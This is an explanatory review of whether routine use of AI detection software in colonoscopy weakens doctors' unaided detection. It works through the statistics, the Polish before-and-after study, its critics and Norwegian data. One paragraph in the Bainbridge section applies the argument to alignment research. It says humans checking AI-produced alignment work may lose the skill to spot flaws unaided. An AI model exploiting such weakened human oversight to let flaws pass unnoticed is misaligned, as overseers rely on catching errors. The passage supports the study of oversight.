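# Loss of expert error-detection skill after routine AI assistance

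## Detecting errors with and without AI help

Radiologists look for tumours, pilots watch for failing instruments, and scientific reviewers look for flaws in experiments. A growing number of these experts now work with software that examines the same material and points to suspicious spots. They often find more problems while the software is running, but using it might also make them find fewer once it is off. Researchers who study industrial automation have examined this possibility for decades. It began to get serious attention in medicine in 2025, when a study of four Polish endoscopy centres reported that within about three months of starting to use AI, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before.

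The dispute over that result is about two quantities, which can move in opposite directions. Unaided detection is how well an expert finds errors or lesions without AI help. Aided detection is how well the expert and the AI tool find them together.

### Searching under uncertainty

Anyone looking for errors has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether one is present. Signal detection theory classifies the outcomes of these decisions. For example, reporting a lesion that is present is a hit, failing to report it is a miss, and reporting a lesion that isn't there is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of lesions present that the observer reports, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses.

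Sensitivity depends on how well the observer can tell a lesion from healthy tissue and on how much evidence the observer requires before reporting one. Lowering this threshold increases both hits and false alarms.

Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a lesion. In January she reports 80 of the 100 lesions (a sensitivity of 80%) and raises false alarms on 90 of the 900 clean images (a false-alarm rate of 10%). In June she finds only 65 of 100 lesions. The 15-point fall in sensitivity doesn't show whether she has become worse at telling images with lesions from clean ones, because she may only have become stricter about what she reports. Signal detection theory's usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In January her d′ was about 2.1. If her false alarms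 have dropped to 36 by June, d′ is still about 2.1, so she discriminates as well as before but has become stricter. If she still raises 90, d′ has fallen to about 1.7, so she has lost some ability to discriminate.

The example assumes that somebody knows which images contain lesions. In ordinary work nobody does, unless a tester has planted known errors beforehand (a seeded-error test). What remains is a count of findings, and the count can fall for three reasons:

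- The observer sees less. The lesion passes through the field of view, but the observer fails to recognise it or dismisses it.
- The observer searches less, so that the lesion never comes into view or gets too short a glance.
- There is less to find, and the observer has not changed at all.

As a rough model, the number of lesions found equals the number present, multiplied by the share the observer brings into view and the share of those the observer recognises and reports. A 10% drop in any of these three factors lowers the total by 10%, so it is impossible to tell from the total alone which factor changed.

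### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while withdrawing the tube. The main targets are adenomas, noncancerous growths that can become cancer. According to *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*, the plan for a trial of one AI detection system, most bowel cancers start as adenomas, so removing them can prevent the disease. The protocol gives two causes of missed adenomas, which match the first two reasons above. The doctor either did not get the whole lining into view or did not notice a visible lesion.

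The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. European and American professional societies set a minimum of 25% for screening examinations (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*). The main evidence that ADR matters comes from *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), which examined 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors at a Californian health-care organisation. The study counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination. The doctors' ADRs ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients whose doctors were in the lowest fifth by ADR had 9.8 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, compared with 4.8 for patients whose doctors were in the highest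 fifth. After adjustment for age, sex, illness and the reason for the examination, each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer.

That is a correlation between doctors, and doctors with a high ADR may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how completely they remove the adenomas they find. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, a Polish screening study of 789 doctors and 485,615 patients, comes closer to isolating the effect of ADR by following changes in individual doctors' rates. Among doctors who started below an ADR of 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Above 26%, improvement made no detectable difference (23.4 against 22.5). Corley and colleagues had found no such threshold. A few points of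 ADR therefore probably matter a good deal for a doctor with a low rate, but it is less clear how much they matter for a doctor with a high one.

ADR still does not measure sensitivity, which depends on how many patients had adenomas, including those whose adenomas nobody found. If a doctor with an ADR of 30% examined 100 patients and 35 had adenomas, the doctor found an adenoma in 86% of the affected patients. If 60 had adenomas, the figure is 50%. ADR also does not count further adenomas in the same patient, or false alarms, because a finding counts only once a laboratory has confirmed it. It therefore cannot separately show a change in the doctor's threshold, as false alarms could for the doctor reading images.

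ADR also depends on the mix of patients. *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and polyp detection rate at endoscopy*, a study of 3,079 hospital patients, reported adenomas in 6.4% of those under 50 and 25.8% of the older group. If the share of patients under 50 at a clinic with those rates rose from one-fifth to two-fifths, the clinic's ADR would drop from 21.9% to 18.0%, even with the same doctors looking just as hard. A French national survey, *Factors Associated with Adenoma Detection Rate and Diagnosis of Polyps*, also linked a high ADR to male patients, a personal or family history of polyps or bowel cancer, and a positive test for blood in the stool. Any comparison of ADR before and after an event therefore needs evidence that the mix of patients stayed similar.

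Researchers can measure sensitivity more closely with tandem colonoscopy, in which the same patient has two examinations in a row. The miss rate is the number of adenomas found only in the second examination, divided by the total found in both. *One in three adenomas could be missed by white-light colonoscopy* (2025) pooled sixteen such studies with 4,101 people and reported a miss rate for ordinary colonoscopy of 34% overall, 12% for adenomas of 10 mm or more, and 50% for flat ones. These figures are probably too low, since an adenoma missed in both examinations is not counted. Few clinics can routinely examine patients twice, so most of the evidence on doctors' skill is reported as ADR.

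### What the software adds

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that analyses the live video and highlights suspected lesions on the screen, usually with a coloured box. The doctor then looks again and decides whether each marked patch is an adenoma, a harmless bump or residue. Spadaccini and colleagues compare the system to a second observer that can flag only lining the doctor has put in front of the camera. CADe can thus raise the share of visible lesions that the doctor recognises. The doctor must still bring lesions into view, and if the doctor withdraws the scope too quickly, both the doctor and the software will miss lesions.

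Doctors find more adenomas with the software on. The same review cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues of 44 randomised trials, in which ADR was 36.7% without CADe and 44.7% with it. In the tandem trials, the miss rate fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.15 per colonoscopy without the software, 0.16 with it). Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed the evidence on each system for Britain's health-technology assessor. They also found higher ADRs, though the gain was not statistically significant for every product, and they found no data on later cancers.

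In all the trials that Downes and colleagues reviewed, doctors knew whether the software was on, and knowing this may change how they search. In a blinded study described by Spadaccini and colleagues, Sinonquel and colleagues showed the output of computer-aided detection (CADe) to a second observer but not to the examining doctor. The software then added only 1.1% to the adenoma detection rate (ADR), a hint that doctors' knowledge of it matters.

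Trials of computer-aided detection (CADe) don't show how unaided detection changes over time. They compare examinations with CADe to examinations without it, often by the same doctors in the same months. If regular use of the software had weakened those doctors' unaided detection, they would do worse in the examinations without it, and the software would look more helpful than it is. Finding a loss of skill requires comparing their unaided examinations with those they did before they had the tool, or with those of doctors who never had it.

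### Four effects and how to tell them apart

People who worry about AI assistance often confuse four different things. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the AI is on or off during the measurement.

Automation bias is accepting a tool's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. This happens while the AI is in use. To measure it, an experimenter might have colonoscopy software draw a box around a harmless fold or leave a real adenoma unmarked, then count how often the doctor accepts the error.

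Complacency is searching or monitoring less carefully because one expects a tool to catch what one misses. It too should be measured with the AI on, but by examining the search itself: how long the doctor takes to withdraw the scope, how much of the lining comes into view, and where the doctor looks. A doctor can be complacent without accepting a wrong box, by moving on too soon. Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use and misuse automation, treat both failings as results of over-reliance, which they say can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions.

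Deskilling is a fall in an expert's unaided performance caused by using an assisting tool. To show it, researchers must measure performance with the AI off and make a comparison that rules out other explanations for the fall, such as a change in the patients.

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice, whatever the reason. It concerns performance without AI, and it can occur where AI was never used, as when a surgeon returns from a year's leave. Practising less can also be a sensible choice. In skill reallocation, an expert practises a task less because a tool does it, and turns to other parts of the work.

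Deskilling and skill decay overlap, and the literature does not keep them apart. Deskilling implies that the tool caused the loss of skill, while skill decay attributes the loss to lack of practice. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define deskilling as regression through disuse, which makes lack of practice part of the definition. They distinguish it from never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires the competence, and mis-skilling, in which the trainee acquires a flawed one. Spadaccini and colleagues instead attribute deskilling to over-reliance, which sounds closer to complacency.

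The difference matters for CADe because doctors who use it keep practising. They still steer the camera and watch the screen through every withdrawal, but the software changes how much detection depends on their own attention. After months of use, they could become less able to recognise a flat adenoma. They could also keep that ability but get used to looking less carefully, even in examinations without the software. Unaided detection would fall in both cases, so switching the AI off and counting adenomas cannot by itself show whether doctors have lost the ability or developed a bad habit.

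### The backup that automation wears away

The classic argument for expecting a loss predates this software. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, then ask the human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which the operator used to maintain by doing the work the machine now does. Manual skills deteriorate without use. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves, since people readily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.

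Operators have to take over from the machine when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, and argued that operators will not monitor a system well after it has run acceptably for a long time. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on human training. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

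Bainbridge's paper is an argument with supporting examples, and it does not estimate how fast the skill declines. Her reasoning applies most strongly where the machine does the whole task and the human only checks the result. The operator she describes no longer controls the plant, whereas an endoscopist using computer-aided detection (CADe) still performs the examination.

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, may become a job of that sort. AI companies plan to hand much of it to AI systems and have people check the results. A software practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, has applied Bainbridge's point about unused skills to people who check the output of language models. Researchers who check alignment work will probably have AI help, but they will have to find errors unaided whenever they have reason to distrust both the work and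 the help. No laboratory can confirm their findings, as one can for an adenoma, and a missed flaw may leave no sign.

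## The view that AI assistance quickly weakens unaided detection

The case that experts lose unaided detection within months rests mainly on the Polish study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared what 19 veteran endoscopists found without AI before and after their clinics began using it. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, so the case depends heavily on the Polish study's methods.

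### Four clinics, before and after

The data came from ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a randomised trial designed to test whether AI helps in bowel-cancer screening. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish clinics in the trial introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus CADe system that draws a green box around suspected polyps. From then on, the processor came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the date of the examination determined whether a patient got AI. The same rule applied to patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening, the group Budzyń and colleagues studied.

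The researchers reviewed records from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, roughly three months on either side of when AI was introduced. Their main comparison uses only examinations done without AI, 795 from before and 648 from after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software, and any doctor who hadn't worked in both periods, so that the comparison covers the same people. All 19 doctors (16 physicians and three surgeons) had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

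The before-and-after comparison is observational. The trial randomised which patients had AI once the clinics were using it, but not which patients came in the autumn and which came in the winter.

The doctors' exposure to AI was also fairly light. In the months analysed, the clinics did 734 diagnostic colonoscopies with AI, about 39 per doctor if the same 19 doctors did them all. Each doctor will have done some more in screening and among the 400 early examinations excluded from the analysis. The doctors also kept practising without AI. The clinics did 648 unaided examinations after the introduction, not far short of the 795 before, and that count leaves out the unaided ones among the excluded 400. Lack of practice is therefore a poor explanation for any loss, and a habit carried over from working with AI is a likelier one.

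### The size of the fall

Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large (p = 0.0089), but the interval is wide, and the true fall could be as small as two points or as large as ten.

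The number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071). Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. So the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients, but about as many per patient when they found any. This is slightly odd, because doctors who overlook more adenomas of every kind should also miss some in patients who have several, which would lower the average. The data are too limited to rule out such a decrease, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.34.

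The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after, with fewer patients in the later period. There is no sign that they missed more of the dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were so few that a fall of nearly half would still fit the data. A six-point fall in ADR would correspond to about 20% more interval cancers by the Californian estimate of 3% per point, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure later cancers.

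### Where the fall happened

The fall was uneven, as the breakdown by clinic and by type of doctor makes plain.

| Group | Before AI | After AI, with it off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| Centre 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
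| 14 male doctors | 148 of 587 (25.2%) | 106 of 474 (22.4%) | −2.9 |
| 5 female doctors | 78 of 208 (37.5%) | 39 of 174 (22.4%) | −15.1 |
| 16 physicians | 199 of 671 (29.7%) | 135 of 574 (23.5%) | −6.1 |
| 3 surgeons | 27 of 124 (21.8%) | 10 of 74 (13.5%) | −8.3 |

ADR fell at all four clinics, though only slightly at Centre 2. If each clinic had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 45 more patients, including 23 at Centre 3 and 13 at Centre 1. Centre 3 is the only clinic where the fall is statistically significant on its own. Its confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from −21.4 to −2.8 (the article prints the upper limit as 2.8, apparently omitting a minus sign).

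Budzyń and colleagues offer two explanations for this pattern. Clinics with a low ADR may have had less room to fall, or the pattern may reflect regression to the mean, with Centres 1 and 3 returning to normal after an unusually good autumn. Regression to the mean could explain why those two clinics fell furthest. It explains the overall fall less well, because the two clinics that started low should then have risen, and neither did.

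The results differ more sharply by the doctors' sex. The five women dropped by 15.1 points (−24.1 to −6.0), while the change among the 14 men (−8.0 to 2.3) could easily be due to chance. The overall figure of six points describes neither group well. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The researchers have no explanation and call for further study. The difference may reflect the clinic pattern, if the women mostly worked where ADR started high.

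Most of the doctors had a lower ADR afterwards, and only four had a higher one. This is better evidence of a general decline than any single doctor's figures, because if nothing had changed, about half of them should have had a higher rate by chance. Each doctor did an average of about 42 unaided examinations before and 34 after, so an individual rate could easily move ten points by chance. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University who had no part in the research, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more at random in so small a dataset, though he thought the result was "certainly a signal".

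### Why the authors suspect the AI

The patients who came in winter may have differed from those who came in autumn, so Budzyń and colleagues corrected for this with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of finding an adenoma change with each factor when the others are held fixed. They first tested factors one at a time, including the patient's age and sex, sedation, how clean the bowel was, the clinic, and the doctor's sex, specialty and experience. The final model adjusts only for those with a statistically significant link to detection, which were the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, and whether the patient had alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss. It also gives each doctor a separate baseline, so that if a doctor with a low adenoma detection rate did more colonoscopies in winter, the effect would not be mistaken for a general decline.

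With those adjustments, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.69 times what they had been (95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). For a patient with the average 28.4% chance beforehand, that means a fall to about 21.5%. Without the adjustments for patients' sex, age group and symptoms, the ratio was almost the same, at 0.70.

The paper also argues that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell even though changes in the patients would normally have raised it. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and more patients had sedation. This is a fair point, but the expected increase was small. Doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of the men and 22.6% of the women, so the extra men would have added only about half a percentage point, and sedation had no detectable link with detection in these patients. The median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would normally lower ADR.

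The comparisons within groups of patients are more persuasive, because a larger share of men can't lower the rate among women under 60. The adenoma detection rate fell by between 6.7 and 8.1 percentage points among women under 60, women of 60 or over and men under 60, but did not fall among men of 60 or over. It also fell in all five categories of reason for the examination, including "unknown", though none of those five falls was statistically significant alone.

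Budzyń and colleagues chose short periods on purpose, reasoning that doctors this experienced would hardly change in three months for reasons unrelated to AI. Johan Hulleman, who studies human reliance on AI at the University of Manchester, drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise. In Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), he called three months a very short time to lose a skill that took 26 years to build, and he suspected that differences between the patients explained the result. The disagreement is partly about whether a new tool can change a veteran's habits faster than the passing of time does. Three months seems long enough for a shift in where the doctors put their attention, but surprisingly short for them to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma.

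The result is also unfavorable to Olympus, which makes the software and has paid fees to the paper's last author, Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, and several of his co-authors.

### Whether trials overstate what AI adds

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same data that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of CADe, because the doctors who did the examinations without AI were using AI in other examinations.

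In these clinics, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) on AI days was 25.3% (186 of 734). That was about three points higher than the 22.4% on AI-off days in the same months, so the software seems to help. But it was also about three points lower than the 28.4% the doctors achieved alone before anybody used the software. A randomised trial makes only the same-months comparison, so any recovery of lost detection would count as a gain.

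Trials have credited CADe with raising ADR by about eight percentage points. If every control group had lost six points, as in Poland, the real gain would be about two. The Polish paper suggests only that a weakened control group might explain the gain "at least in part". For that to be right, doctors in the other trials must have used the software enough, before or during the trial, for their unaided work to suffer.

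The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a reply printed with them, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori repeated the point about control groups and added that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI. This is roughly what one would expect if trials exaggerate the benefit, but it could also mean that the software works less well in everyday use.

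The Polish figures support the argument only weakly. The gap between 22.4% and 25.3% could easily be due to chance, with an interval of roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points. The drop in ADR from the earlier period to the AI days is also uncertain, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02). ADR would also be lower on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

### What the authors think went wrong

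The article's title refers to deskilling, but the researchers' explanation is about attention. They assume that people who are used to a decision aid come to over-rely on it, and are then less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Marcin Romańczyk, the gastroenterologist in Tychy who led the research, told Michigan Public that doctors are "subconsciously waiting for the green box" and not paying so much attention. He told Fortune that it was a "Google Maps effect" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*). Drivers who once worked out a route from a paper map now wait for the phone to show them one.

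Romańczyk acknowledged that all of this is conjecture. The team had not expected the result and had collected no data on its cause. They had no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the scope, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. In the article they rely on other people's experiments, including one in which doctors' eyes moved less while the AI was on and a mammography experiment, which Hulleman helped to lead, in which people searched less well when they expected AI support. Hulleman calls that a "safety-net effect", but he still doubts the Polish result.

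The size of the drop surprised the authors. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had thought there might be a small effect and that experienced clinicians would be less affected. Neither wants doctors to give up the software, and Romańczyk thinks its green boxes help him do better colonoscopies. Both advise endoscopists to track their detection rates with and without AI to catch any change early.

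In these interviews neither man said whether the loss would wear off, and their data could not have shown it. The clinics never stopped using the AI. They only switched it off on some days, between days when it was on, so the December reply is imprecise when it describes a reduction "once AI was withdrawn". In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closest to addressing reversibility in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial that found no significant change after doctors had stopped using CADe. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear some time after the tool is gone. This would reconcile the two results, but neither study tested it by following the same doctors through both conditions. Still, Mori, who co-wrote both articles, now considers a temporary effect possible.

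### How the result was received

Bloomberg's *AI Eroded Doctors’ Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025) appeared on 12 August, the day the study went online. The headline overstates the result, because the doctors detected fewer adenomas but slightly more cancers after the AI was introduced. Rogelberg made a more consequential mistake by giving 28.4% as the detection rate with the AI on. It was the doctors' unaided rate before they had the tool, which is why the later drop attracted attention. If it had been the rate with AI, the study would only have shown that doctors find less without a helpful tool than with it.

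Specialists took the finding seriously but were more guarded about its cause. Omer Ahmed of University College London, in an editorial quoted by GI & Hepatology News, warned against "the quiet erosion of fundamental skills". Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Five weeks after publication, the American College of Gastroenterology ran a review of the study, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, under a subtitle about whether AI could be "making us worse".

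The journal's correspondents mostly accepted the result and argued about its meaning. Van de Sande and colleagues saw it as skill reallocation. They wrote that endoscopists with a reliable tool might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining and judging which lesions matter. They saw no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work without AI, and they proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish data show no compensating gain in detection, since ADR on AI days was also below its old level. But ADR would not capture better judgement about which lesions matter, so their interpretation remains possible.

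Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, brought up sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of precancerous growth that Budzyń and colleagues had left out of their ADR. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, and said that trials should test this.

Their reply was more tentative than their first interviews. In August, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December, they and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for high-quality clinical studies "to determine whether this effect is genuine".

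## The view that no loss of skill has been shown

The best argument for the view that no loss of skill has been shown is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme from 1 January 2022 until December, starting a few weeks after the four Polish clinics had introduced AI. The clinics gave the freed appointments to diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension among their study's limitations as a possible confounding factor, meaning that it could have lowered detection by itself.

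### A different winter

The introduction of the software and the suspension overlap almost completely. Because the researchers left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, most of the examinations in the "after" group took place during the suspension. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the new patients.

A change in the patients could easily explain part of the fall in the unaided ADR, but explaining all of it would take a large hidden difference between the new patients and the usual ones. The clinics did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 648 without AI and 734 with it. Suppose that 795 of the 1,382 were the usual kind of patient, with the old ADR of 28.4%, and that the other 587 were spread evenly over AI days and AI-off days. Those 587 would need an ADR of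 about 14% to pull the unaided rate down to 22.4%. That is half the usual rate and close to the rate among the study's patients under 60 (14.8%). People who have waited months for a non-urgent examination may well have fewer adenomas. But the median age fell only from 62 to 59, so the new patients would need to have had much less disease than other people of their own age and sex.

The statistical adjustment may not have removed all confounding. The regression model splits patients at the age of 60, so a 61-year-old and an 80-year-old fall in the same group, and it combines all reasons for examination other than alarm symptoms. Data from the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these details matter. Experienced doctors there found polyps of 5 mm or more in 49% of surveillance patients (people under follow-up for earlier polyps or cancer) but in only 26% of patients with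 symptoms, and the odds rose by about 17% with every five years of age. In Poland, the reason for examination was unknown for 35.1% of patients before AI was introduced and 39.8% after, so the model could not fully adjust for it. Zhou thought that some confounding probably remained. She also found it unclear whether the trial had randomised all the patients in the later AI-off group.

However, the recorded reasons don't suggest a healthier group. The share of surveillance patients rose slightly, from 15.0% to 17.1%, and the share with alarm symptoms barely changed. Romańczyk said that a change in the mix of patients had also complicated any follow-up, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*.

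In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, the professor of clinical AI, suggested instead that the near doubling of procedures could have left doctors tired or short of time, and that new technology often brings other changes in how a clinic works. Workload would explain the result only if the doctors' total workload had risen, and the article reports only the diagnostic part. The clinics had room for more diagnostic patients because screening had stopped, so the total may have stayed about the same.

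The near doubling is also uncertain. The four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the first period. Because these numbers are so similar for separate businesses, the researchers seem to have aimed for about 200 from each, although the article mentions no such target. If they did, the actual autumn total was higher and there were fewer newcomers in winter, so the newcomers' ADR would have to be even lower to account for the fall.

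The missing withdrawal times could matter a lot. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* cites research in which each extra minute, up to 13 minutes, could raise ADR by 6%. If that means six percentage points, examinations one minute shorter would account for the whole Polish fall. If it means 6% of the existing rate, the doctors would have had to save about four minutes, which seems a lot. Either figure may exaggerate the effect of time, because finding more adenomas also makes an examination longer, as polyps take time to remove. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, a large multicentre study, names this as its main limitation. Even if withdrawals did become shorter, the doctors might have been hurrying because of a crowded schedule or because they had got used to relying on the software.

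Regression to the mean may also have contributed to the fall. A clinic's rate in any one season reflects its usual performance plus some luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next season. A clinic with an unusually high rate has probably been lucky, so its next figure will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. Centre 3 started at 39.7%, the highest of the four. If its long-run rate were 35%, it would record 39.7% or more in roughly one season out of ten, and there is about a one in three chance that at least one of four clinics would be this lucky. If so, Centre 3's real fall, to 27.6%, would be about seven points rather than twelve.

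Regression to the mean can explain a fall at a single clinic picked out because its rate was high. It can explain a fall in the average of all four only if that average was unusually high by chance in the autumn, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The clinics introduced the software for a trial, not because their detection rates had just peaked.

### Detection with the software on

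Results from the days with AI partly test whether only the doctors' unaided detection changed. If so, they should have matched or beaten their old rate with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same Olympus system raised ADR by about a fifth. A similar rise would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached 25.3%, with an upper confidence limit of about 28.5%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software.

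A difference in patients could explain the whole fall in detection on AI-off days without any change in the doctors' skill, if the later patients had about a fifth fewer adenomas. The AI-day rate of 25.3% would then correspond to about 32% in the earlier patients, a gain from the software not far below the one in the earlier trial.

The reply is that a weakened doctor lowers the joint result too, because CADe can only mark what the doctor brings onto the screen. For example, a doctor who brings 80% of adenomas into view and recognises 80% of those finds 64%. With software that lifts her recognition to 95%, she finds 76%. If she then grows careless about exposing the lining and brings only 60% into view, she finds 48% alone and 57% with the software, so even her aided result is below her old unaided one. The results from the Polish AI days fit this pattern. They fit less well with a loss of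 recognition alone, since the software would have made up for most of that loss and kept the aided result near 76% in this example.

Another possibility is that the software added little. At Zhou's unit at Stanford, ADR was 40.1% with CADe and 41.8% without it during a three-month trial. If the Polish system was equally unhelpful, the rates on days with and without AI measure the same thing and can be pooled. The pooled rate after the system was introduced is then 24.0%, a fall of about 4.5 points that is unrelated to whether the AI was on.

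Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of other clinics in the screening programme that had no AI that winter. Figures from such clinics would help to tell these explanations apart, because the suspension would have changed their patients too.

### Ahmad's comment and the advanced adenomas

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) write in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Omer Ahmad's editorial comment treated the Polish study as the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling through AI. They cite Ahmad and the journal's correspondents for the main objections to the study, which are that the two patient groups differed, the article lacked withdrawal times, and it covered only nineteen doctors. Their last objection is that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find "difficult to square with genuine skill loss".

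This last objection is weaker than the others. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as ADR, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, but these are mostly large, and the tandem studies showed that doctors seldom miss large ones. A doctor who had become slightly less careful would miss small and flat growths first.

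The steady number of advanced adenomas is also a problem for the critics' own explanation, that the winter patients had fewer adenomas. If those patients had a fifth fewer of every kind, the doctors should have found about 0.049 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy instead of 0.063. They should also have found fewer cancers, but they found slightly more. Advanced adenomas and cancers are so rare that the data can't exclude a drop of a fifth in either. Still, if critics cite the advanced adenomas as evidence that the doctors kept their skill, the same numbers are equally good evidence that the patients stayed the same.

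### Six experts in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed the same doctors before they had CADe, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, aiming for at least 100 per doctor in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The software was GI Genius, sold by the device maker Medtronic.

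The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's endoscopy registry uses this measure instead of ADR because it needs no laboratory result. The researchers expected CADe to raise detection among both experts and less experienced doctors, and they expected the gain to last after CADe was removed. The experts' rate hardly changed. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe, then fell to 36.3% once it was removed. After adjustment, that was no different from their starting rate.

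| Expert | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Change, before to after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 of 216 (36.1%) | 73 of 213 (34.3%) | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | −7.6 |
| B | 31 of 83 (37.3%) | 36 of 103 (35.0%) | 41 of 107 (38.3%) | +1.0 |
| C | 11 of 95 (11.6%) | 13 of 100 (13.0%) | 11 of 117 (9.4%) | −2.2 |
| D | 93 of 325 (28.6%) | 64 of 312 (20.5%) | 64 of 255 (25.1%) | −3.5 |
| E | 13 of 91 (14.3%) | 22 of 100 (22.0%) | 13 of 47 (27.7%) | +13.4 |
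| F | 78 of 265 (29.4%) | 83 of 260 (31.9%) | 81 of 259 (31.3%) | +1.8 |
| All six | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) | −1.1 |

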